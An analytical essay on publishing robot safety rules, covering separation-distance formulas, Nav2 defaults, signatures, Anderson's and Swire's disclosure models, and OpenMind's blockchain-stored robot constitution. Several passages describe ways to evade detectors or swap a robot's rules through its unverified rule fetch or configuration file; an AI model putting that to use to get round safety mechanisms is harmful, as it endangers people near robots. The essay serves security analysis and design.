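# Publishing robot safety rules: public inspection and the security of the safety mechanism

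## What robot safety rules are and what can be published

A robot safety rule is a stated limit on what a robot may do, such as a minimum distance from people, a cap on speed or steering force, or a list of things the robot must refuse. It can be written as a sentence, a formula or code. The hardware and software that enforce the rule are the robot's safety mechanism. "Robot" here includes automated cars and drones as well as factory arms and vacuum cleaners. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, uses the word just as broadly.

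Makers differ in how much of their robots' safety rules they show to outsiders. Some print the limits in a public manual, some publish the code, and some show the code only to a certifier. A rule takes several forms between the written sentence and the robot's motors, and whether makers should publish it depends on which form they would be publishing.

### From a sentence to a motor stop

A rule from OpenMind, a robot-software developer that stores its rules on a public blockchain, requires a household robot to "maintain a minimum distance of 50 cm from humans unless explicitly instructed otherwise". Anyone who reads the rule can spot the exception and ask who may give the instruction. But the wording doesn't make clear whether the robot only has to avoid driving to within 50 cm of somebody who is standing still, or also has to stop early enough to leave 50 cm when somebody walks towards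 it.

An engineer has to decide, because the robot needs a distance at which to start braking. Industrial robotics has a standard way to work this out. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

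$S_p$ is the separation at which the robot must act. $S_h$ is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, $S_r$ is the distance the robot moves before it reacts, and $S_s$ is the distance it moves while stopping. $C$ is how far a hand or foot can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. If the robot cannot measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s when the person is closer than half a metre.

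The person's walking often makes up most of the total distance. The arm in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop, and a person walks 0.85 m in that time. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a distance of about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m, before any allowance for sensor error, for the UR10e, a larger arm with a stopping time of 0.1 s.

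The survey's figure of 0.236 m may be too low. The survey gives the arm's speed as 5 m/s and its stopping distance as 50 mm, but an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 0.1 s travels 250 mm. With 250 mm in the formula, the result is 0.436 m, nearly double. An outsider can notice this only because the survey prints the inputs along with the result.

The same arithmetic applies to the household robot. If it rolls at 0.3 m/s and has the reaction and stopping times of the arm in *Safe physical HRI*, it travels about 10 cm before it stops. To leave 50 cm between itself and a person, it must start braking at roughly 0.6 m if only its own approach counts, or at about 1.44 m if the person is walking toward it, again before allowing for sensor error. Both distances are consistent with the same published sentence.

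A program then has to apply the number. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* documents one such program, part of an open-source navigation package for robots. ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, describes it as a filter on speed commands. The filter passes commands through unchanged while the zone around the robot is empty, and scales the speed down or sets it to zero when something enters. The program runs on an ordinary processor with any kind of sensor and, according to the documentation, has no hard real-time safety certification.

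In this program the 50 cm rule comes down to a few settings: a circle, a radius of 0.5 and the action "stop". Other settings decide whether the robot will actually stop for a person, and nobody could guess them from the sentence:

- The program draws the circle around a reference point on the robot's base. If the robot's body extends 20 cm from that point, a person at the edge of the circle is only 30 cm from the robot.
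- By default at least four sensor readings must fall inside the circle before the robot stops.
- For three-dimensional camera data, the default is to ignore everything higher than 0.5 m above the floor. The robot would register a standing adult's shins and miss a hand reaching over it.
- If a sensor stops sending data, the robot stops after two seconds by default. A person walks 3.2 m in that time.

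The sensor adds errors of its own. Bricher and Müller tested four deep-learning methods for finding people with a depth camera beside a factory arm. Processing delay alone increased the required separation by as much as 1.4 m. Beyond about 5 m from the camera, they had to allow for position errors above 0.5 m, the entire distance set by the 50 cm rule. In certain poses, a recognition method did not find the person at all. These results come from one camera and an uncertified research system, so they are little guide to how a given home robot would perform, but any robot that relies on a camera will have some delay and error of this kind.

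Once a robot has come to a full stop, a tester can measure the distance left between it and an object without needing the code or the settings. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a public test protocol, uses this measurement.

### What a maker can disclose, and to whom

The maker of the 50 cm robot can therefore publish or withhold at least six things. The last, the cryptographic key, protects the rule against changes.

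| Item | In the 50 cm robot | What outsiders could check | What an adversary could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The sentence and its exception | Whether the rule is sensible and who may suspend it | That an instruction can lift the limit |
| Parameters | Trigger distance, assumed walking speed, stopping time | Whether the number fits the sentence | Where to stand to halt the robot |
| Code | The filter on speed commands | Whether the program applies the number in every case | Programming errors to exploit |
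| Detection thresholds | Four readings, nothing above 0.5 m | Which people or postures the robot would miss | How to go unnoticed, or how to fake an obstacle |
| Test results | The gap left after a full stop | Whether the robot keeps the rule in practice | The conditions in which it fails |
| Keys | The private key that signs the rule file | Nothing of use | How to issue a false rule |

The decision about whether to publish is easiest for the private key, since publishing it would help only an adversary. It is probably hardest for detection thresholds, because they show what the robot fails to detect, which is the most useful information for both safety engineers and adversaries. Publishing the wording of the rules reveals the least to an adversary, but as the arithmetic above suggests, it also lets outsiders check rather little.

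The maker can choose among four degrees of disclosure for each item. It can keep the item secret. It can use restricted disclosure, showing the item only to regulators, certifiers or named auditors. It can allow public inspection, which lets anyone read the item, whether or not they may reuse or alter it. Or it can make the item open source, publishing the code under a licence that lets anyone read, reuse and modify it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) begins by separating the last two, which people often confuse. Access to the source code is not enough to make it open source, because the licence must also allow people to modify the code and redistribute their versions. A company that puts its braking code on a website but forbids anyone to reuse it has allowed public inspection only.

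A maker can combine different degrees of disclosure. It might publish the wording, show the code to a certifier and keep the key secret. The draft of what became IEEE Standard 7001-2021, described by Winfield and colleagues, builds on this idea by rating transparency from 0 to 5 separately for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. At the first level, users get a manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances. Certifiers get documents on how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels they may need the source code. Winfield and colleagues concede that transparency conflicts with security, "where lack of transparency is often a first line of defence". Cryptographers have long disputed how much protection secrecy provides. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay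 secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

### Reading a rule and changing it

Read access is the ability to see a rule or its code, and write access is the ability to change either one on a working robot. Computer security treats these as separate privileges, as in the *access type* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark apply the distinction to attacks on factory robots. They ask separately whether an attacker can see information about the system and whether the attacker can send it data, execute commands on it or corrupt what it stores.

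Publishing a safety rule lets anyone read it without giving them write access to the robots that use it. This is true even under an open-source licence. Someone who downloads the Nav2 filter and deletes the stop command has changed only the copy on their own computer. A robot running the filter behaves as before until someone with write access installs the altered copy on it.

Robots with public safety documentation differ in how easily users can change their safety settings. iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* is a public page about a small programmable floor robot. The robot caps its speed at 0.306 m/s so that it can stop at a drop, and it reverses only a short way because its drop sensors are all at the front. The same page gives a one-line command that switches off both limits and lets the robot drive at 0.460 m/s, though the limits return temporarily whenever the robot runs a built-in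 behaviour. Trossen Robotics' *Create® 3 Setup*, a guide from another firm that uses the robot, has the safety features off by default. Standard Bots' *Safety*, a chapter in the public manual of a robot arm, lists worst-case response times of up to 600 ms for an emergency stop through the arm's safety input and up to 1,600 ms for one pressed on a tablet or in a browser. Changing the arm's safety settings requires a PIN.

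A PIN only protects one robot from the people standing next to it, so a maker that sends rules to thousands of robots over a network usually uses a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure. The issuer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to everyone. To sign the rule file, the issuer runs it through a hash function, which condenses the file into a short digest, and then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The robot receives the file and the signature, computes the digest again, and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Anyone else with the public key can run the same check, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes.

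Suppose such a file contains the 50 cm rule and an intruder changes "50" to "5". The digest changes, so the old signature no longer matches, and the intruder cannot make a new one. The robot will therefore accept changes only from the rule's issuer, even though anyone can read the rule.

Signing rule files keeps altered rules off a robot only if the robot refuses files that fail the signature check, because a signature only makes changes detectable. An intruder who can replace the checking program or the public key stored on the robot can load any rule. An outdated rule with a genuine signature will also pass unless the robot keeps track of versions. NIST warns that the scheme depends on keeping the private key secret, and that following the standard does not make a product secure. A valid signature on a rule file also does not show that the robot obeys the rule.

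### Four parties with different kinds of access

Some people can defeat a robot safety rule without breaking into anything, and the person who wrote the rule is one of them. Discussions of robot security tend to focus on attackers. Karachristou and Clark list current and former employees, competitors and dissidents, and sort them by how close they can get to the machine. That list is too narrow for deciding what to publish because it leaves out people who don't need to break in.

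An owner may want to remove a limit. A Create 3 user, for example, may find the robot's 0.306 m/s speed limit too low. Owners have physical access to the robot and often have write access by design, so publishing the rules mainly saves them the trouble of finding which setting to change.

The remote intruder starts with no access and needs write access to do harm. This intruder can find a flaw to exploit in published code, but other people can also find the flaw and have it repaired first.

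A bystander can exploit a cautious robot without altering anything. Someone who knows that the robot always stops for people can trap it in a corner by standing in front of it, and no signature or PIN can prevent this. Publishing the rules makes a limited difference here, because bystanders can learn much the same thing by watching the robot for a few minutes.

A manufacturer may also make a robot that does not follow its stated rules. Locks and signatures do not constrain the manufacturer, because it holds the private key and can change whatever it likes. Openness does, provided that outsiders can compare what the manufacturer has published with what the robot does.

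## When publishing a defence helps the defender and when it helps the attacker

A published safety rule reaches both the researcher who would report a flaw in it and the intruder who would exploit that flaw. Cipher designers, and later computer system designers, have argued since the nineteenth century about which gains more, and much of what they worked out applies to robots.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

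Kerckhoffs's principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article about army codes by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. The article sets six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could share through a long campaign. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it does no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the code tables, dictionaries and machines that an army hands out to its officers, and he expressly excluded the key, the word or number that sets up the cipher for a particular group of correspondents.

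His reasons were practical. An army that gives every officer a code dictionary may lose a copy in any skirmish, and its commanders cannot easily agree on a new one in the middle of a war. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's cipher grille, a plate with holes cut in it, which seemed to him unbreakable but had to be kept secret.

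A robot maker has the same problem as the army. If it sells 50,000 home robots, each one contains a copy of its safety program that the buyer can take apart.

Kerckhoffs's principle is narrower than the slogan "no security through obscurity" suggests. Keys must stay secret, and Kerckhoffs also required that correspondents be able to change them at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget this second requirement. The principle also doesn't mean that publishing a weak design will strengthen it, or that the owner of a strong design has to publish it.

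Kerckhoffs did want openness, but for a separate reason. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that reveal keys. He urged the French war ministry to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly, students could pass on to anyone and neighbouring countries could copy.

A maker could accept the principle, design its robot as if every intruder had the code, and still keep the code private as one more obstacle. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), which applies lessons from computer security to the debate about transparent AI, concedes that this may delay an attacker, who first has to figure out how the system works. It objects to relying on that delay, which can create a false sense of security, and argues that secrecy tends to weaken designs over time by keeping out criticism.

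The evidence for this last claim is mostly professional experience, and Hall and colleagues say that much of it survives as folklore. They don't ask developers to disclose every detail, and they cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's condition that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. Many small robotics projects may have nobody studying their code.

### Anderson's equivalence

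In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a model to argue that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The model starts from how testing improves software. Take a bug that causes a failure $\varepsilon$ times per hour of testing on average. The chance that it goes unnoticed for $t$ hours is $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. Testers tend to find the common bugs early, so the ones left in a well-tested program are mostly rare. Anderson shows that in a large program, the number of bugs with a rate near $\varepsilon$ is roughly $K/\varepsilon$, where $K$ is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. Adding up the failures that the surviving bugs cause gives the program's failure rate:

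$$E(t)=\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\cdot\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{K}{t}$$

Doubling the testing therefore halves the failure rate. If $K$ is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will fail about once in the next 10,000 hours, and an attacker who tries inputs at random needs about that long to find a flaw.

Now suppose that everyone can read the source code and that this makes each bug $\lambda$ times easier to find. The defenders' $t$ hours do the work of $\lambda t$ hours without the code, which cuts the failure rate to $K/(\lambda t)$. But the attacker also finds the remaining bugs $\lambda$ times faster, so the rate at which the attacker succeeds is

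$$\lambda\cdot\frac{K}{\lambda t}=\frac{K}{t}$$

This is the same rate as before. With $\lambda=5$, the defenders' 10,000 hours count as 50,000, but each of the attacker's hours also counts as five, so the attacker still needs about 10,000 hours.

The paper's derivation has two slips. In the main text, Anderson sums only the terms $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, which counts the surviving bugs but leaves out how often each one causes a failure. His appendix has the correct expression, the integral above. For the case in which bugs are harder to find, he replaces $t$ with $t/\lambda$ and writes the result as $K/(\lambda t)$, although the substitution gives $\lambda K/t$. The conclusion still holds, because if every bug's rate falls to $\varepsilon/\lambda$ for both the earlier testers and the next attacker, the integral gives $\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda}$, which is $K/t$ again.

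The cancellation works only if the defenders tested with the same access that the attacker has now. A maker breaks this condition if it tests for 10,000 hours without outside readers of its code and then publishes the code. If the earlier testers worked without the source, an attacker who has it needs only 2,000 hours at $\lambda=5$. If the defenders then test for another 8,000 hours with the source, the attacker needs 10,000 hours, but would have needed 18,000 if the code had stayed closed. Once the defenders have tested for 100,000 hours since publication, the figures are 102,000 and 110,000, a gap of about 7%. In this model, publishing late therefore gives the attacker an advantage that fades slowly, while a maker that publishes before most of the testing avoids nearly all of it.

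A closed maker can also have an advantage over the attacker, because its engineers have the source code and the attacker does not. With the same numbers, the attacker would need 50,000 hours after the engineers had tested for 10,000. Anderson replies that tens of thousands of outside trial users of a big commercial product, who also lack the source code, soon do far more testing than the staff. This is less reassuring for a robot, because customers may discover a bug in the braking code by being hit, rather than by losing some work as they would with an office program.

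### What upsets the balance in a robot

Anderson sets out the assumptions in a later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent of one another, testers must find them at random, and the maker must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. He compares the result to a theorem in economics that says all the usual kinds of auction raise the same amount of money. Real auctions raise very different amounts, but the theorem is useful because it shows which conditions to look at.

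Of these conditions, the last probably fails most often for robots. Anderson observed that most attacks on networks at the time exploited flaws that already had a repair, but users had not installed it. Users can have good reasons to wait, since an update may stop a critical system from working. A factory would have to halt a production line to update its robots, and a home robot may sit unplugged for months. Anderson cites the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that if a program has a great many unrelated flaws, finding and announcing one barely strengthens the copies that get the repair and makes the other copies trivial to attack.

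Some evidence supports the second half of Rescorla's argument. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of an early first attack. But because the study is about announcing flaws rather than publishing a design, it gives a maker little reason to hide working code. It does support coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after the maker has had time to repair the flaw.

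Some makers ignore reports. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time somebody reported them. His own group once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publication, and the vendor spent all nine arguing internally about which department was to blame. If a robot maker behaves like this, outsiders who read its code will find flaws that only attackers act on. Keeping the code closed doesn't make such a maker fix its flaws, however. In Anderson's experience, some vendors shipped repairs only when publicity forced them to, so the threat of publication helped get flaws fixed.

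The model also counts all failures equally and describes their long-run rate. The owner of a defaced website can restore it from a backup and learn from the attack, but if an intruder disables a robot arm's separation limit while somebody is standing beside it, the maker learns too late to protect that person. The months just after publication, when the attacker has the advantage, therefore matter more for a robot than the eventual balance does. A maker can reduce this risk by letting reviewers read the code before the robots go on sale.

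Whether publishing helps the defender also depends on the size of the program. Anderson's extreme example is a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker finds one of them in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who work for a million hours find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that they have found the attacker's bug is roughly one in a thousand. In large software, then, the attacker has a structural advantage whether or not the code is open. But a filter that only scales down speed commands can be short enough for a few careful people to read every line. Anderson's statistics don't apply to a program that small, and publishing it probably favours the defence, because reviewers can hope to find all the bugs.

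Secrecy is riskier for machines with long service lives, and an industrial robot can easily stay in service for 20 years. Anderson describes the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, which had been around for about 20 years and which few people outside the payment industry had studied. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology became largely ineffective. Its obscurity had kept away the people who would have reported the flaws.

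### Swire's model

Anderson's model barely covers defences that depend on surprise, which were the starting point for the American law professor Peter Swire. He wanted to know when computer experts are right that there is no security through obscurity, and when the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right.

Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Publishing makes sense when it helps defenders a lot and attackers little, which open-source developers assume is normal. Secrecy makes sense in the reverse case, which soldiers assume is normal. When disclosure would help both sides a lot, it makes sense to share the information with selected defenders. Secrecy achieves little when disclosure would help neither side much, such as when everyone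 already has the information.

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could find out for themselves. Swire (2001), in an early draft of *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates this with a pit on a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against the first trespasser. After that, its value depends on how many times trespassers try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell others. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another somewhere else. A high wall doesn't depend on surprise, and Swire puts modern encryption in this category.

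The model ranks its variables only as high or low, without numbers. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack, 2004), a security specialist's comment on a draft, argues that $L$, the amount an attacker learns from each attack, is harder to estimate than Swire allows. Shostack thinks defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions because they expect a secret to last for weeks when it won't. Swire agreed in reply that $L$ is often hard to estimate.

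Another critic, the security specialist Dave Aitel, objected in *Security & Obscurity* (2004) that surprise hardly matters in software, because an attacker with one copy of a program can run it as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this does not hold when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. Both points matter for robots, because an attacker can buy some robots in shops but has limited access to others that are kept behind a fence.

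This section uses two invented cases. The first is a fleet of 50,000 identical home robots. The second is a single machine that moves hazardous material in a guarded building and stops if anyone unauthorised comes near.

| Swire's variable | Fleet of home robots | Single guarded machine |
|---|---|---|
| How many attacks | Unlimited, on a robot the attacker has bought | Perhaps one before guards respond |
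| How much each teaches | A lot, since the attacker can open the robot and repeat any test | Little, if guards catch the attacker or the alarm is silent |
| Whether attackers share lessons | Easily, and one lesson works on 50,000 robots | Possibly, but the lesson fits only one site |
| Whether the defender can alter the defence | Only by an update that has to reach every robot | Staff can move a sensor overnight |

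For the home robots, secrecy lasts only until one capable buyer examines a robot. Publication gives that buyer little help, and it also reaches repairers, researchers and worried owners. The maker could not send the material to these groups separately without attackers getting it too. This favours publishing the rules and the code, as long as the maker can deliver repairs.

For the guarded machine, publishing the sensor positions would help an intruder plan the one attempt that matters, and hardly anyone outside the building could use the information to improve the defence. Disclosing the positions only to a certifier would bring most of the benefit. If the machine is a catalogue model, however, secrecy protects less of it, because the intruder can buy another one and practise on it beforehand. Only details particular to the site, such as where the sensors are and when the staff move them,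 would still be unknown to the intruder, so the owner would lose little if the manufacturer published the standard code.

The home-robot column has a weakness too. Aitel reminded Swire that people notice when a chair is stolen but may not know when they have been hacked. Similarly, a maker will rarely learn that a buyer is testing its robot in a garage, so it may still believe that something is secret after attackers have shared it.

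### Defences that work by detecting someone

One objection to applying Kerckhoffs's principle outside cryptography is that ciphers have an unusual advantage, because an enemy who knows the method still has to guess the key. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values. A detector has no such key, so knowing its method is most of what an intruder needs to beat it. For example, if a patrol robot raises an alarm only when at least four sensor readings show a person, an intruder who knows this has to keep the number of such readings to three or fewer.

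Swire makes a similar exception for surveillance. Attackers find out about a pit the first time somebody falls in, but a burglar can rob a house without ever learning that it has a hidden camera. If the owner keeps the recordings private, burglars learn little even from repeated break-ins. On this view, a detector that gives no sign when it detects something can stay secret for a long time, and keeping it secret is worthwhile.

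The objection is weak against a distance limit. A rule that the robot must stay 50 cm away from people protects them whether or not an adversary knows about it. Knowing the rule may help a prankster block the robot, but nobody can use it to make the robot drive into someone. Bystanders could learn the distance by watching anyway, and people who live with the robot have good reason to know it. So the limit meets Kerckhoffs's requirement about as well as a cipher does.

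A detection threshold is harder to judge because the effect of publishing it depends on whom the robot is trying to detect. In a home robot, the threshold is meant to protect people who are not hiding, so publishing it mostly helps the defender. If the software ignores everything higher than half a metre above the floor, as Nav2's default for camera data does, a parent or safety researcher who reads this can demand a change before the robot runs into a hand. An adversary could use the same fact, but somebody who is already in the house and wants to hurt a person has easier ways to do it.

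The objection is strong for the patrol robot, because its threshold exists to catch people who are hiding. The value of secrecy then depends on Shostack's variable, which is how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Suppose the alarm threshold has 64 possible settings and the robot visibly stops whenever something crosses it. An intruder who can present test objects needs about six attempts to identify the setting, since each attempt can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Unreliable sensors would raise that number somewhat. If the alarm is silent, the intruder learns nothing about the setting, however many attempts they make.

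The owner could keep the code public and treat the threshold as a secret key, changing it often, but this gives only limited protection. A threshold that is too high misses people and one that is too low triggers constant false alarms, so the usable range might run from two readings to eight. That leaves seven possible values, and a careful intruder will prepare for the most sensitive one. Hiding the setting still forces the intruder to do more, because a two-reading alarm is harder to get past than an eight-reading one. The owner could publish the permitted range along with the code. If the same threshold also decides whether the robot stops for an innocent passer-by, somebody independent should see the current setting, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whom the robot will miss.

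### What AI that finds flaws has changed

Anderson wrote when people did nearly all the searching for bugs. By 2026 AI systems could do much of it, which led at least one company, the scheduling software maker Cal.com, to stop publishing its production code after five years of open source. Bailey Pumfleet argued in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that exploiting a program used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI system scan a public codebase for weaknesses. His example was a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD kernel, the core of a family of open-source operating systems known for their attention to security. An AI system found the flaw and produced working attacks within hours.

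The company still offers an open version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, but it has rewritten the login and data-handling parts of the code that serves its customers. Without those rewrites, closing the source would have hidden little, since anyone could have kept a copy of the published code.

In Anderson's model, a faster search tool that both sides have makes no difference in the long run. Existing code is more exposed at first, however, because it was tested at human speed. If AI makes the search 50 times faster, a flaw that would have taken an attacker 10,000 hours to find takes 200. This gives attackers a temporary advantage, like the one a maker creates by publishing late, and it affects closed programs too. Defenders can remove much of it by running the tools on their own code before attackers do.

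Whether closing the source helps depends on how much better AI systems are at reading source code than at analysing the compiled program that customers receive. If the difference is large, closing the source gives some protection, at least for a time. That protection shrinks if AI systems become good at decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into readable code. A reader commenting on FOSS Force (2026), an open-source news site that criticised Cal.com's decision, predicted that all software would soon be open for practical purposes. Neither the comment nor Pumfleet's announcement includes a measurement of the difference.

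Cal.com's own record doesn't settle whether open code is safer. GCVE's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, describes a bug that let an attacker take over any user's account by supplying that user's email address. The entry dates from January 2026, when the code was still open. It lists a repair and no known exploitation, but not how the bug was found. An advocate of openness could cite it as a serious flaw that somebody reported in time, and an opponent as the sort of flaw that an AI system will find first next time.

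Pumfleet also complains that each AI scanning service finds different flaws, so none can establish alone that a program is secure. Anderson had similarly noticed that a program that looks reliable to one human tester may fail quickly for the next. He saw this as a reason to have many testers. Open code can attract them, although an attacker needs only one scanner to find a flaw that the others missed.

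A robot maker would gain less than a web company from closing its source code, as Cal.com did. Cal.com's customers use its service over the internet, so the company can keep its production code on machines that attackers do not own, as in the situation Swire described in his answer to Aitel. A home robot's safety program usually has to run on the robot, because braking cannot wait for a network, and an attacker can buy the robot. If the maker closed the source, that attacker would still have the compiled program, but everyone who might have reported a flaw would lose the readable version.

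AI may change how quickly flaws must be repaired more than it changes the case for secrecy. A web company can fix its own servers the day it learns of a flaw, while a robot maker has to get the fix onto machines that other people own. A fleet that needed several weeks to update was still reasonably safe when finding a flaw took months. If AI cuts that time to hours, the same fleet is exposed for almost all of those weeks, so a maker that wants to publish its safety code first needs a faster way to update its robots.

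## OpenMind's robot rules on a public blockchain

OpenMind, a San Francisco startup, makes OM1, software that lets AI models control humanoids, robot dogs and other machines. The code is open source under the MIT licence, according to the project's introductory page, OpenMind's *OM1*. The company put its robots' behavioural rules, including the 50 cm rule, on a public blockchain. It wanted the rules to be readable by anyone and impossible to change in secret.

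### How a rule gets from the blockchain to the robot

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep with no central authority. The computers collect new entries into blocks. Each block contains a digest of the block before it, so altering an old entry breaks the link to every later block, and the other computers reject the altered copy. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, also stores small programs called smart contracts. A smart contract has a public address, holds data and runs the same way for every user. Its author can reserve some functions for an owner, meaning whoever holds a particular private key. A contract cannot access anything outside the blockchain, so somebody has to report any outside event it depends on, such as a delivery or a collision.

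OpenMind's contract holds a text. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Paragraph is All It Takes*, the company's technical report, describe how a robot dog used such a contract:

1. One AI model turned the camera image into a sentence such as "You see a person", and another turned speech into text.
2. A program joined these sentences into a short description of the robot's surroundings.
3. Another program downloaded the rules from the blockchain and inserted them into the prompt, the text that a language model receives as input.
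4. The language model answered the prompt with a command such as "turn left".
5. The robot's own software turned the command into leg movements.

The rules therefore work like any other instruction to a chatbot. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the rules "strongly influenced, but not deterministically controlled" what the robot did. The team usually ran the language model at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that makes its answers vary, so the same rules and surroundings could produce different commands.

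A robot constitution is a list of behavioural rules, like this one, written in ordinary language for the AI model that controls a robot. OpenMind's begins with science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, introduced in 1942. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. OpenMind added the 50 cm rule and a requirement to treat people and other robots with kindness and respect at all times.

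A language model is too slow to keep a robot that distance from someone walking toward it. OpenMind's *Architecture* gives expected response times of 300 ms for the small model that handles urgent actions and 2 s for the main one. At 1.6 m/s, a person walks 48 cm in 300 ms. If the robot noticed someone at 50 cm, only 2 cm would be left by the time the faster model responded, and the robot would not yet have started to brake.

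In *Configuration*, OpenMind tells developers to leave collision avoidance to separate low-level control loops. Those loops have their own settings, and OpenMind describes no connection between them and the contract. If OpenMind changed "50 cm" to "1 m" on the blockchain, the language model would receive the new number, but the program that brakes the robot would presumably keep the old one.

### The chief executive's argument

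Jan Liphardt (2025), OpenMind's founder and chief executive, makes the case for this design in *How do you trust a robot you've never met?*, an article in the business magazine Fortune. He points out that people can look up a driver's rating or rely on a doctor's training, but have nothing similar for a robot. He warns that someone who took over a household robot remotely could use it to open the front door from inside.

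Liphardt's answer is transparency. OpenMind publishes its code, and its robots download their rules from Ethereum when they start up. The robots' AI models exchange messages in plain language, and the software logs them so that people can audit decisions. Liphardt calls the rules "public, verifiable, and tamper-resistant". He has an interest in the argument, since his company benefits if customers accept public rules as a reason to trust a robot.

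The argument is partly right. A digital signature would already keep intruders from altering the rules, but it wouldn't stop OpenMind from signing one file for its robots and showing journalists another. Everyone who reads the contract sees the same text, and every change to it leaves a public entry. This is a real check on the manufacturer, and it doesn't require every owner to look, because one researcher who reads the contract weekly can warn the others.

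But the check covers only the text in the contract, and the robot acts on a copy that it requests over the web from a server holding the blockchain's data. OpenMind lists three steps, which are to build the request, send it and extract the rules from the reply. None of these steps includes checking the reply against the blockchain. An intruder who controlled the server could apparently send the robot a version with "5 cm" in it while the public text still had "50 cm".

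Anyone who can edit the robot's configuration file can bypass the blockchain rules more easily by deleting them, since they are just one entry in the file's list of inputs, next to the camera. The file must also contain a second set of rules, which OpenMind describes as "hard-coded" and modelled on Asimov's laws. Whoever sets up the robot writes these rules and can change them without leaving any public trace. The language model receives both sets, and OpenMind doesn't specify in its instructions which takes precedence if they conflict.

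There is also little evidence that the rules make the robot safer. Zhong and colleagues report that the robot "consistently" behaved safely, but they don't give a number of trials or compare the robot with one that had no rules. Measuring the rules' effect would require both. (Google DeepMind has measured how rule texts affect its own models.) Zhong and colleagues also report that the model's output often referred to the rules, but a model can mention a rule and then break it.

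The robot's behaviour also depends heavily on other parts of the prompt, as an episode in the technical report shows. The team had told the language model to act as a dog, and when it received collision-avoidance data, it turned towards the obstacles. When asked why, it said it was trying to smell the dangerous object. The team fixed this by rewording the sensor data, for example by adding that a human 32 cm to the left looked scared. Someone who had read only the rules could not have predicted the behaviour before or after the fix. Because OM1 is open source, a careful reader could find the wording of the sensor messages, but few people who look up the rules will look for it.

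### What the compliance check tests

OpenMind's contract follows a draft standard that the company wrote with engineers from the blockchain firm Nethermind. *ERC-7777* (Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proposes that humans and robots join "charters", contracts that each hold a set of rules and check that members comply. The draft, which appears in the collection Ethereum Improvement Proposals, was still under review in December 2025. The collection includes reference code as an example for developers to build on, and OpenMind's deployed contract may differ from it in places.

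In the reference code, only the charter's owner can issue new rules. Each new set gets the next version number, and anyone can still read the earlier ones. The owner can therefore change the rules in force, although the history is hard to alter. Zhong and colleagues call the rules "immutable" but also count the owner's ability to update them as an advantage. They suggest that people and robots might one day vote on changes, but the reference code has one owner with one key. Anyone who stole that key could issue new rules too, though everyone would be able to see them.

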